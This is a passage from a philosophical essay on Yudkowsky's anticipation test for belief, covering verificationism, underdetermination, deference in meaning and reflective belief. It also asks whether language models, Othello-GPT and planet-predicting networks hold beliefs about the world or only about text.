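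Church's proof does not apply directly to the anticipation test. Ayer's definition requires only that suitable premises exist, and Church could always construct one. The anticipation test depends on what a particular person expects, given what she already accepts. The English student does not believe any compound sentence linking alienated resublimation to a kettle and a cat, and he will not start to expect anything of Wilkinsen's novels just because a logician can write one down. If he came to believe such a compound, his sentence about resublimation would no longer float, which seems right, since he would then have something to check.

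Joining "Gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second" to "The Absolute is lazy" with an "and" is a simpler trick that does work against the test. A woman who accepts the combined sentence expects the crash at a certain tick, and would be less sure of the tick if she thought the combination false. The whole sentence therefore passes, even though it includes the claim about the Absolute. The obvious remedy is to test each half separately while assuming the other. This works whenever the halves contribute separately to what she expects, but the parts of a scientific theory often don't.

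### Expectations need a background

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, she also relies on other laws and on theories of how her instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or something else she relied on is wrong, but not which. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He concluded that the positivists had been wrong to look for a separate set of experiences that would confirm or refute each sentence.

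For example, the belief that heat flows through metal from hotter parts to cooler ones is not enough to predict which side of the metal plate will be warmer. Suppose two physicists both hold this belief. The first assumes that the plate has been in its present position for an hour, so she expects the side near the radiator to be warmer. The second saw the teacher turn the plate around two minutes ago, so he expects that side to be cooler.

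Roderick Chisholm made a similar objection to Lewis in 1948. A woman who closes her hand on a doorknob may not feel it if her hand is numb. A sentence about a physical object therefore implies a terminating judgment only when combined with further sentences about the observer and the conditions, and those sentences raise the same difficulty.

Because predictions depend on background beliefs, it is also harder to decide which belief to drop when a prediction fails. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the large planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of the place he had calculated. When Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, he tried the same remedy and proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit. There was none, and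 Einstein showed in 1915 that this time Newton's theory was wrong. In both cases the observations contradicted a group of beliefs, and astronomers needed further work to find the false one.

Applied to a single sentence, the reconstructed formula measures whether adding that sentence to everything else the holder accepts would change what she expects. This is reasonable to measure, but the answer can change when her other beliefs do. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, does not predict a planet's path without a law for the force, and the law of gravitation gives a force but no motion without the second law. A student who has learned only one of these laws might find that it predicts nothing about the planets, but he would be wrong to throw it away. A negative result is a serious complaint only when nobody can say what further belief would connect the sentence to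 experience, as with the Wilkinsen sentences.

### The past, mathematics and the departing spaceship

Most beliefs about the distant past pass the test easily. Someone who believes that dinosaurs died out long before there were people expects to find no human skeletons beside theirs. But some past facts have left no trace. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the number of hairs on his head was either even or odd, and nobody will find out which. In 1936 Ayer treated sentences about the past as rules for predicting the historical evidence for them, so "even" and "odd" would not differ in content. By 1946 he preferred to say that such sentences imply what an observer would have seen under certain conditions. He admitted that nobody can meet those conditions now, since the observer would have to live at another time.

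In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky considers the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No experience will ever count for or against this claim, but he calls it meaningful, because the particles could have been in that arrangement, and false, because they were not. He therefore rejects as too strict the rule that a sentence must make a sensory difference to have meaning.

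Pure mathematics is difficult for a different reason. Some of it plainly guides expectation. Someone who puts two sheep and then three more into an empty pen expects to count five. *2008 Articles/Summaries*, a LessWrong page summarising Yudkowsky's essays, connects our sense that 2 + 3 = 5 must be true with how well the rules of addition predict observations. But a perfectly coherent reasoner assigns zero probability to 2 + 3 being anything but 5, so the probabilistic formula leaves her with nothing to compare. The formula makes sense only for people who can be unsure about mathematics, as everybody is about some of it.

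Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then does well, because a believer expects that no computer search will ever find an exception. The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, rules out no search result. However long a machine goes without finding another pair, there may be one further on. The axiom of choice does worst. Roughly, it allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that adding this axiom to the other standard axioms of set theory proves no new theorems of arithmetic, so accepting it gives nobody a reason to expect a different result from any calculation. It does change what mathematicians can prove about infinite sets, and they expect their colleagues to accept the proofs.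 But the English student also expects his professor to accept "alienated resublimation", so expecting others to accept a statement is not enough to pass the test.

The positivists avoided the problem by exempting mathematics as analytic. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* contains no such exemption, and it needs either one or some other account of how the axiom differs from the student's sentence. The natural candidate is inference, since mathematicians derive a great deal from the axiom by rules anyone can check. But then anticipation would not be the only thing that can make a sentence worth believing.

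Yudkowsky's own test case was a spaceship sent at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, by the time the colonists arrive they will be too far away for any signal from them ever to reach Earth. Whether the ship still exists after it passes beyond contact makes no difference to what anyone on Earth will experience. But in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that the answer could affect a real decision, because people who thought the ship would cease to exist would have no reason to send it for the colonists' sake.

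### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky denied being a logical positivist in an August 2008 essay, *No Logical Positivist I*. According to *2008 Articles/Summaries*, he argued that some meaningful statements are very likely true or very likely false even though nobody can test them. His example was again the chocolate cake in the Sun. He explained that many untestable beliefs combine concepts that people have already linked to experience, such as suns and cakes, within general frameworks such as space and time. The positivists could have replied that they held this view too, since many of them accepted sentences built up logically from verifiable parts. Yudkowsky is closer to them on the meaning of the cake sentence than his title suggests. His explanation requires the concepts in a sentence to be connected to experience, even if the sentence as a whole is not, so it allows "chocolate cake" but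 rules out "alienated resublimation."

That explains how we can understand a claim about the vanished ship, but not why we should think it true. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky argues that we assign probability to a set of simple physical laws because they account for a huge amount of evidence, and those laws imply that matter does not disappear when it gets too far away. We do not assign a separate probability to the ship's survival. If we believe the laws, we should believe what follows from them, which he calls belief in the "implied invisible".

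By contrast, someone who thinks that a monster eats the ship believes in an "additional invisible", an unobservable event that the laws do not imply. So does someone who sends a photon into empty space and believes, without any reason, that it hit a speck of dust on the way, or someone who is firmly convinced that Caesar had an even number of hairs. Yudkowsky advises leaving such claims at the probability they had before any evidence, which for the hairs is about one half.

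The argument relies on a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories deserve more credence, with simplicity measured by the number of bits needed to write down a theory's laws. If the laws of a universe fill a 100-bit computer file, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible files of that length, so each one starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs about 100 bits of evidence to become credible. A law that ships vanish beyond a certain distance would lengthen the file, but a billion more galaxies obeying the same laws would not. If that law took another 20 bits to write, the longer theory would start out about a million times less probable (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and no observation could reduce the difference, because both theories give the same probability to everything anyone will observe.

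The same reasoning deals with Bertrand Russell's 1921 suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. No observation could refute this. But such a world would have no past to produce the fossils and memories, so a description of it would have to list them separately, and Yudkowsky's rule penalises a theory that must specify such details one by one to match the evidence.

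These replies abandon the criterion in the form that *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* suggests, where each belief must produce anticipations or be discarded. They apply it instead to the model as a whole, whose credence must still come from predicting what people observe. We can then test a single sentence by removing it. If we deny that the ship continues to exist, we have to add a law and our predictions get no better. If we remove "Wilkinsen is retropositional" from the English student's beliefs, his model gets shorter and predicts the same things. The physics student can likewise drop "heat conduction" without changing what he expects of the plate. The revised test therefore separates the spaceship from the passwords, which the original could not do when applied sentence by sentence.

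But anticipation is no longer the only criterion. The theory on which the ship survives and the theory on which it vanishes would score the same for their predictions, and only simplicity favours the first. Someone who rejects this use of simplicity can still hold the stricter view. Shalizi doubts that verificationism has a single living defender, but *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's essays, defends a strong version of it, on which beliefs that do not constrain expectation are, with some caveats, meaningless. It begins with an imaginary world that has its own physics and stories. If nothing connects such a world to ours, it is hard to say what calling it real adds. The rule Yudkowsky proposed in 2012 supports the same conclusion, since it allows a statement to be true or false only if it concerns things we could find by tracing causes and effects. The spaceship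 meets that rule because we can trace it from the shipyard where people saw it built.

Yudkowsky also admits an exception to his advice about additional invisibles. Suppose someone claims that if you say the word "Niblick", undetectable demons will torture an unimaginably large number of people somewhere no one can ever check. No evidence can change the claim's tiny prior probability, but the number of victims could be so large that the threat still dominates a calculation of expected harm. He regards this as a case where his advice fails in theory, but says he cannot think of one where it fails in practice.

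The colony is a more ordinary example of a belief that matters but can't be tested. A donor who pays for the ship expects never to hear from the people it carries. She gives up her money because she thinks they will live and be happy, and by Bain's definition she fully believes it.

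## Predicting words and predicting the world

The physics student expects the teacher to accept "heat conduction", and he would be surprised if it were marked wrong. His belief that the phrase earns marks easily passes the anticipation test, and he will find out within a week whether it is true. By this test, he does believe something when he answers, but the belief is about the teacher.

Yudkowsky could accept this. He calls the answer an attempt to guess a password, and nobody can attempt that without some idea of which passwords work. But he would then have to narrow his claim that the student has no belief to say that the student has no belief about the plate. Students who guess this way expect nothing in particular of the plate, but they differ in whether they know they are guessing. Some guess knowingly because they want to pass and do not care about heat, while others mistake the phrase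 for knowledge and so also have a false belief about themselves.

### What makes an expectation about heat?

It is hard to say why the student's expectation of a good mark isn't an expectation about heat. If he trusts his teacher to know physics, he should think she is more likely to accept "heat conduction" when it is the true explanation than when it isn't. The probability he gives to a good mark then depends on whether the sentence is true, so the sentence doesn't float under the reconstructed formula.

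One remedy is to hold fixed what other people will say or approve. Let A stand for this. A belief B is then about heat, and not only about what people say about heat, if there is some observation E of the hot object for which

P(E | B, A, K) ≠ P(E | not-B, A, K),

where K is again everything else the holder accepts. Once the student supposes that the teacher will accept "heat conduction", it makes no further difference to him whether heat really moves through the metal. A classmate who understands conduction still expects lower readings further from the radiator, whatever the teacher thinks. If the teacher announced that from Monday the right answer would be "radiant heat", the guesser would change his answer and go on expecting the same of the plate.

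This condition does not rule out beliefs from hearsay. The American who believes there is a church in Nice learned it from others, but he expects to find a steeple there, not just people who agree with him. The blind woman learned the colour of ripe bananas from sighted people, but she expects a yellow one to be soft whatever anyone says.

### What a language model is trained to predict

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is the average surprisal of the next token. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so it is Yudkowsky's logarithmic score with the sign reversed. For a text of N tokens,

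loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a text continues "near side is warmer", and the network gives these four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 2, 1, 1 and 3 bits, which makes the loss 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token. If training raises the probability of "warmer" to 1/4, its surprisal falls to 2 bits and the loss to 1.5. (Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

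The loss depends on which words came next, not on whether they were true. If the text is a nursery tale in which the moon is made of green cheese, the network does best by giving "cheese" a high probability. A perfect predictor of human writing would also predict our mistakes and our fiction.

Posttraining makes a chatbot more like the student in the classroom, because people then rate its answers. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Before posttraining, a model might be as likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment as with an insult. If the developers tell their raters to favour neutral answers, the model will learn to write something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan describes the trained model as predicting which likely words its users and raters would most approve of, which is almost exactly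 what the student does.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if language models have any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. This conclusion matches the belief about the teacher.

### Two meanings of "experience"

Even this much assumes that a network can anticipate something. Yudkowsky asked people what they expect to experience, and with people it rarely matters how broadly we define "experience". The word can mean a conscious episode, such as feeling warmth on one's palm, or, more broadly, any input a system receives, such as the signal from a thermostat's sensor.

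If only conscious episodes count as experience, a language model anticipates experience only if it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it is. If any input counts, the model's next-token distribution is literally an anticipation of experience, because each token of the training text is an input.

There are reasons to accept the broader sense. A woman who walks downstairs in the dark and puts her foot down for a step that isn't there was expecting a step, although she may have been thinking about something else. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that psychologists routinely study unconscious perception, and that researchers explain insect behaviour in psychological terms without assuming insects are conscious. Whether a belief needs a conscious believer is a separate dispute, which belongs with the theories that define belief by dispositions.

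But the broader sense makes the test very easy to pass. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word anticipates its inputs, and so does a program that predicts tomorrow's demand for electricity. Few people would say that the keyboard has beliefs about the subject of the message, or that the program has beliefs about the cooking that uses the electricity. A language model that passes the test in this sense is in the same position as the student. It anticipates something, but we still have to ask whether any of its anticipations are about the plate.

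### Why predicting text may not be enough

Shanahan argues that producing correct words does not count as belief, at least for a language model by itself. Someone who gives such a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" seems to be asking about history, and someone who writes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" seems to be asking about a novel. In both cases the model computes which words are likely to follow. In Shanahan's view, a system can know that "Burundi" is a likely completion of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi lies. Similarly, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be knowing a fact about the world, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one.

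The distinction is sound, and it is the same as the one between predicting the teacher and predicting the plate. But it leaves open whether a network has also come to track where countries are, as a means of predicting words about them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) objects that Shanahan infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. The classroom example shows why that inference fails. Two students may both care only about their marks, but one memorises phrases while the other realises that the surest way to get marks on unfamiliar questions is to learn how heat moves. Only the second student has beliefs about the plate.

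Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) ask in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* why anyone who insists on the lowest-level description should stop at words, when they could equally say that the models only crunch numbers.

Shanahan also argues, independently of the training goal, that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless its holder can revise beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A woman who is unsure about Burundi can look at a map, ask a friend or go there, but a language model on its own can do none of these things. Shanahan compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't believe any of it.

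In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller ask what anyone could learn from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

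The octopus does well at small talk. When the woman on the other island describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it cannot build one or comment on the design, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as the man often did to messages with similar words. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks but gets no useful answer. Bender and Koller typed a plea about a bear and some sticks into GPT-2, a language model of the time, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus has only ever received the expressions, so they conclude that it had no way to learn the relation.

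Chatbots now answer such pleas much better, but this does not refute the argument, because they learned from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two islanders' small talk. A simpler part of the story has held up better. If someone put a coconut, a mango and a rope in front of the octopus, it couldn't tell which was the coconut. This alone doesn't prove that it lacks beliefs about coconuts, because the blind woman couldn't pick a yellow card out of a row of coloured ones either. But she connects "yellow" to things she can hold and taste, while the octopus can connect its words only to messages and expects only messages.

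Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (which trains systems by rewarding the results of their actions), made a related criticism in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that a model of the world would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can predict only what a person would say. He also denied that they make predictions in any substantive sense, because nothing that happens can surprise them. Patel objected that one can ask a model what it expects a user to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but said that it would not change if the user replied differently. Patel also suggested that next-token prediction is itself a guess followed by a correction. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to what it says.

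Each man is right about a different stage. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote. It has no influence over that token, and a bad guess changes its weights. When a finished chatbot writes, the next token is drawn from the network's own distribution. The distribution then works as a plan for what to write, and nothing that happens can show it to be wrong.

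The user's reply is different because it comes from outside. Suppose a chatbot estimates that the middle of the plate is at 40 degrees, and the user types that her thermometer reads 55. The weights stay the same, but the activations change, and with them the chatbot's estimates for other points on the plate. Patel's own example was a model that starts a mathematics problem, writes that it has chosen the wrong approach and begins again. Such revisions usually disappear when the conversation ends, and Sutton wants learning that lasts. That is a reasonable requirement for intelligence, which was his subject, but it seems too strong for belief. A man with severe amnesia may be surprised by a thermometer reading at noon and forget it by evening, but he did believe something about the plate at noon.

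### Text that depends on the world

Much of what people write depends on what has happened, so modelling the world can help predict the text. Suppose the training text includes records of temperatures measured every ten centimetres along metal bars, in whole degrees from 20 to 83. A network that has learned nothing about such records gives each of the 64 values a probability of 1/64, for a surprisal of 6 bits. After "60, 54, 48", a network that has learned how temperature falls along a bar might give "42" a probability of 1/2, for a surprisal of 1 bit. This lowers the surprisal by 5 bits per reading, and training favours whatever produces that reduction.

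However, the rule "subtract the same number again", which has nothing to do with heat, produces it too. Both have the same loss as long as the numbers in every record fall in a straight line. They predict different numbers when a record mentions that the bar changes from copper to wood halfway along.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a difference in a world small enough to check, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc on the board, and the colours keep changing.

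The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the network's only task was to predict the next one. The researchers didn't give it the rules or a board, or any indication that C3 is beside C4. In games it had not seen before, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

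*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that this ability came from the game records, not from earlier training on ordinary text. With the smallest set of random games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 49% of the time when trained from scratch and 74% of the time when pretrained on text. With the largest set, both rates fell below 0.1%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of them on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes never got below 20%, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simple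 form in the same network by classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe classified a single disc as black instead of white. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They concluded that the representation could control the network's predictions, at least in some situations.

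Othello-GPT therefore had states that tracked the board and influenced its predictions, although it was trained only to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as a leading example in arguing that language models represent the world. A sceptic can reply that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board completely, so one could describe the board as a summary of the text. No amount of text determines where the coconuts are on an island, and much of what people write is mistaken or made up.

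### A network that predicted planets

The physicist's version of this experiment gave a less encouraging result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit.) The question was whether the network had found Newton's law of gravitation on the way. According to that law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at a distance r is

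F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant.

The researchers reasoned that how a learner extrapolates from a few examples shows what it has understood. They trained the network further on a small set of correct forces and asked it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance between the planet and its sun. For other samples, it returned different but equally strange formulas. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

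Vafa and colleagues obtained a similar result with Othello. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they trained a network to reproduce the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had learned enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all it was originally trained to do.

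A network that fails to find Newton's law of force could still have expectations about planets. Johannes Kepler had no correct law of force, but he predicted the planets' orbits before Newton was born, and he certainly had beliefs about Mars. It is more damaging that the network's answers implied a different law for each sample, because someone with a settled view of why planets move should apply it everywhere. However, the network had to learn a new kind of answer from few examples, which may explain some of the failure.

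In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network started with no information about which intervals were close together in space, and even after training it had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise to make the network more robust, and varied how many earlier positions it could use.

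When the network could use only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force on the planet almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use the last hundred, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. The first network had learned to compute forces, as Newton did, and the second had learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

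The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, because a curve through a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. If we scored beliefs only by the accuracy of the next prediction, we would have to prefer Kepler's model. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model would predict well in situations very unlike those in training, though they did not test this. If they are right, what an expectation is about depends less on its accuracy in ordinary cases than on how it changes when the conditions change. The teacher could learn more about a student by asking what would happen if she replaced the plate with a wooden one than by asking for a tenth reading on the same plate.

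### Systems that can look and act

Shanahan has since explained that he never meant to prove that a language model cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He thinks it was originally used for situations where someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. For example, a person can find out whether a pot across the room is full of water by walking over and looking, which a simple chatbot cannot do. Shanahan describes a series of systems that the word fits increasingly well, from models that take in images, through those that fetch web pages or run programs, to robots. Many chatbots in 2026 can do all of these things except move about.

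Images alone do not settle the matter. In his first paper, Shanahan warned that a model might write "This is a picture of a dog" because the picture contains a kennel. As with the student, we can test for this by keeping the kennel and removing the dog. If the caption stays the same, it did not depend on the dog.

A system that can execute code can produce any number of the input-output pairs that Bender and Koller said were missing from a language model's training text. In another of their thought experiments, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on a public website, but never from what the programs do. They take a program's meaning to be the function that links its inputs to its outputs, and the training text contains no such pairs.

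Suppose such a system writes a program to simulate the metal plate and then runs a check on it. Before the result arrives, the network gives a probability of 0.95 to "passed" and 0.05 to "failed". The check fails, so the surprisal is −log₂(0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits. This time the surprising token came from a computer running the program, not from a person deciding what to say next. The network was predicting how the world would respond to an action, which is the kind of prediction Sutton found missing.

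What the system does next matters at least as much. If it finds the line that made heat flow from cold to hot, fixes it and expects the next check to pass, it has revised an expectation because of the result. If it writes "I see the problem" and submits the same program again, that sentence is verbal behaviour, like the student's "heat conduction".

The whole system, rather than the language model inside it, may also be what has the expectation. Shanahan's example is SayCan, a robot that carries out household tasks. If someone asks it to clean up a spill, its language model rates finding a sponge as a useful step, whether or not there is a sponge nearby. A separate part of the robot uses the sensors to judge that. Only the two together could have an expectation that is contradicted when there is no sponge at the sink.

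Forecasts test Sutton's claim in another way, and they do not require a body. Suppose a model's training ended in January, and in March someone asks it how likely a certain river is to flood in June. Nobody has written down the answer yet, so the model cannot have stored it. One forecast proves little, but over many questions we can use the logarithmic score. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores −1 bit per question. One who answers 0.7, and is right seven times in ten, scores

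0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ −0.88,

which is better by about 0.12 bits per question, or 12 bits over a hundred questions. The look-up machine could do as well only if its builders had made the forecasts themselves.

A good score would show that a system trained on text can predict what will happen, but not quite that it does more than predict what people would say, because well-informed people are often right about rivers. Separating the two requires cases in which the usual opinion is wrong, such as the one the teacher in Yudkowsky's essay created by turning the plate around. Nearly everything written about radiators implies that the nearer side of a plate will be warmer. A chatbot that had learned only what people write would still expect this after a user typed in readings that contradicted it. A chatbot that modelled how heat moves would suggest that somebody had moved the plate,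 and would expect the far side to cool over the next ten minutes. The essay is probably in the training text, so a fair test would need a different case.

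## Believing sentences one only partly understands

People learn much of what they know from other people's words, and they often accept a sentence before they can say what would make it true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of both simply as common deciduous trees. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong.

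Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Most people who buy gold can't distinguish it from a good imitation, and they rarely need to, because jewellers and chemists can. Speakers defer to someone when they use a word but leave that person to settle what it applies to.

Suppose Putnam reads on a park label that the tree on the left is an elm and the tree on the right is a beech. He has no idea which leaves to look for on which tree. He does expect the leaves to differ, which he would not if the label had called both trees elms, so he expects something of the trees and not only of botanists. But if a gardener had swapped the two names, Putnam would have expected exactly the same of the trees, though his two beliefs would have been false instead of true. His beliefs are therefore more specific than anything he expects to see.

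Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, made the point directly about belief in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows that it stiffens the joints and has affected his wrists and fingers. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

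Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and personal history, in a community where doctors use the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His complaint is true there, but it is about a different condition, since nobody in that community has a word for arthritis in our sense. The man's beliefs differ between the two communities although nothing inside him does, and until the doctor speaks he expects the same aches and the same reply in both.

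The first man gives up his claim rather than defending it as true in his own private sense of "arthritis", which suggests that he had meant by the word whatever doctors mean by it. This counts against the objection that he was mistaken only about a word. Other philosophers accept Burge's verdict but add that beliefs have a second, "narrow" kind of content, which the two men share and which explains why both rub their thighs and call the doctor. The anticipation test measures something close to narrow content. If the word "belief" covers both kinds of content, a person may believe much that the test cannot detect.

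By this reasoning, the physics student's "heat conduction" means what physicists mean by it, even though he couldn't explain it. His sentence therefore rules out a plate that is cooler on the side nearer the heat source once its temperatures have settled, though he wouldn't be surprised to see one.

Burge limits this generosity. If a man thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we would not conclude that he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. The student probably falls within the limit, since he knows that conduction has to do with heat and would not offer it as the cause of an eclipse. But deference only gives his sentence a meaning. It doesn't show that he believes the sentence, because he could say it with the same meaning as a guess, a lie or a line in a play.

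### Intuitive and reflective belief

In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), the French anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that "belief" covers two psychological states, just as "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. One of these states, intuitive belief, is held in a store he calls the data-base, and the mind freely uses anything in it as a premise. Someone who hears the doorbell, for example, believes at once that there is a person at the door and walks towards it without considering her reasons.

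A reflective belief is a representation that a person holds inside another belief, which gives her reason to accept it. She stores V(R), where R is a sentence or thought and V is a "validating context", such as "my teacher, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that …" or "it has been proved that …". The context matters because people also store sentences they reject. Someone who believes that John said the Earth is flat stores "the Earth is flat", but only as something John said, so she doesn't plan journeys by it.

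Sperber accepts the objection that someone who trusts a speaker may drop the frame and store only what she was told. A traveller who asks a railway employee for the last Sunday train to Oxford and hears "At 11:45" may just store the time of the train. But people cannot always drop the frame. Sperber gives the example of Lisa, who has only ever used "the Sun" as the name of one object, and whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. She has no general concept of a sun to store the sentence with, but she can store that there are millions of "suns", whatever her teacher means by that. She will repeat the sentence, agree with it and conclude that there are many things like the Sun, so people would ordinarily say she believes it.

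Another child, Bob, learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows each word but has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for them to be one. His belief comes close to floating, because he expects little from it except his teacher's approval. Sperber still counts it as a belief. He argues that if belief required proper understanding, nobody could believe in a religious mystery, which is by definition beyond human understanding, and much of what anthropologists and historians study would no longer count as belief. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, accept some of these consequences. They hold that a person can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, which is close to Yudkowsky's position.

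A reflective belief can be fully understood. Most people can see that 13 × 19 × 37 = 9,139 only by multiplying, so they believe it because of the calculation. Sperber thinks most scientific beliefs are of this type, even among scientists. A pupil may first accept a theorem because her teacher said so, and later accept the same theorem because she has followed the proof.

Unlike Yudkowsky's account, this one depends on why the student accepts the phrase. When he guesses, he has no grounds for accepting the sentence, so he has no reflective belief about the plate. If the teacher marks the answer correct and he trusts her about physics, he acquires one. He still expects nothing new of the plate, so Yudkowsky would see no difference in him before and after.

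The philosopher François Recanati replied to Sperber in the same issue. He denied both that what Bob accepts has an indeterminate meaning and that Bob's attitude differs from ordinary belief. He proposed that a thinker can use a word he does not understand in a thought and mark it, in effect, as "in my teacher's sense". The thought's content then depends on what the teacher means by the word. On this view, a student who trusts his teacher simply believes that heat conduction warmed the plate, although he grasps the idea only through her. Recanati thus places the defect in the student's understanding of the thought rather than, as Yudkowsky does, in the believing.

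Deferring to others for a word's meaning works only if someone knows what it means. Physicists know what "heat conduction" means, but perhaps nobody knows what "alienated resublimation" means, in which case the English student has no content to borrow. Yudkowsky treats the two students alike because neither expects anything in particular. Deference still distinguishes them if no expert understands the literary phrase, which his later test of the professors could establish.

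Daniel Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion is the closest to Yudkowsky's. In "How to Change Your Mind", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reserves "belief" for the states that we cite to explain what people and animals do. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a sentence, so a dog can believe that its dinner is in the bowl, but only creatures with language have opinions. A person's opinions can also fail to match his beliefs, as when he sincerely endorses the sentence "Flying is safer than driving" but still grips the armrest at every bump.

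A student who sincerely accepts "heat conduction" as the explanation, and would defend it against a classmate, has an opinion about the plate without the corresponding belief. Yudkowsky would say much the same. But an opinion is more than verbal behaviour, because whoever holds one is committed to its truth and can be embarrassed by contrary evidence. A student who only guesses "maybe heat conduction" has not made that commitment.

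### What people born blind know about colour

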